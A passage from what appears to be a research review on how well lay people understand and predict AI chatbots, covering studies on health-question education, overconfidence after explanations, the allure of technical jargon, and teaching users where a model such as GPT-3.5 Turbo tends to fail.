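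Teaching may have a clearer effect when it covers one particular use. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health*, gave Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both reduced people's intention to ask about riskier health problems, and the animation reduced it more (2.42 against 2.69 on a 5-point scale). Neither had this effect for less risky problems, which suggests that people had learned to distinguish between the two kinds of problem. However, the researchers measured people's intentions, which are easier to change than their habits.

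### Overrating one's understanding

The extra confidence of the people who watched a video resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, a well-known result in psychology. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the research by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in which people thought they understood how things such as bicycles and zips work, but became much less confident when they had to explain the mechanism in detail.

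A similar test for attention would be to ask people who have watched the machine video to explain in detail why the word "formally" leads to "Dear", and then check whether they become less confident.

People can also overrate their understanding of an AI system after seeing explanations meant to help them understand it. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of a system's decisions felt that they understood it, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Familiarity with AI does not seem to solve this problem. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that ChatGPT users with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance by more than novices did. That study did not test the effect of teaching, and people who know more about AI may be overconfident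 for other reasons.

### The pull of technical detail

Technical vocabulary may make an explanation more satisfying without making it better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge good and circular explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included neuroscience that added nothing to the logic, and people without advanced training preferred these. The same paper cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, and explanations that add an empty label for the thing to be explained.

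Later results are mixed. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without the superfluous neuroscience. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate the related finding that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. The appeal of technical detail therefore seems to depend on the audience and the kind of detail, and we can't assume that it applies to AI.

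The original experiment would be easy to adapt. A circular explanation might say that a chatbot wrote a formal letter because it responds to requests for formality with formal text. A second version could add that it does this "through multi-head attention over the context", which is true but doesn't explain why the letter was formal. If people preferred the second version, the added term would be making the explanation more attractive. Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show this, because their machine video introduces the term together with a simplified but real account of how attention works.

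### Lasting effects and prediction

Most of these experiments measured the effect of teaching almost immediately. In Chen and colleagues' second study, the whole session took a median of about 19 minutes for people who watched a video. Fan and colleagues also tested persuasion straight after the tutorial. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that pupils who attended a workshop used a language model better in a science task two days later. But the pupils came from one school, and their timetables determined who attended, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Two days is also short compared with the months or years that people use chatbots.

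Reliance is also a poor measure of whether people can predict what a model will do, because someone may reject an answer simply for contradicting itself. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction more directly by teaching people where a model tends to fail. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier tried this kind of teaching, but it did not make people more accurate at answering questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer themselves.

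In one study, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 questions, learned about its strengths and weaknesses, and then answered again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied what they had learned to questions it did not fit. The study had no control group and used the same questions twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The lessons also covered a single model's weaknesses, and that kind of information soon goes out of date.

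Knowledge of how models work should last longer, and researchers could test it by asking participants to predict changes in behaviour. Suppose a user tells a chatbot without a memory feature to reply formally. Participants could predict whether the next reply will be formal, whether a new conversation the next day will start formally, and whether a stranger's conversation will. They could also predict what would happen if the company trained the model on the choices of raters who prefer formal letters. The machine video helps only with the first prediction, so viewers would have to guess the others even if they remembered every word.
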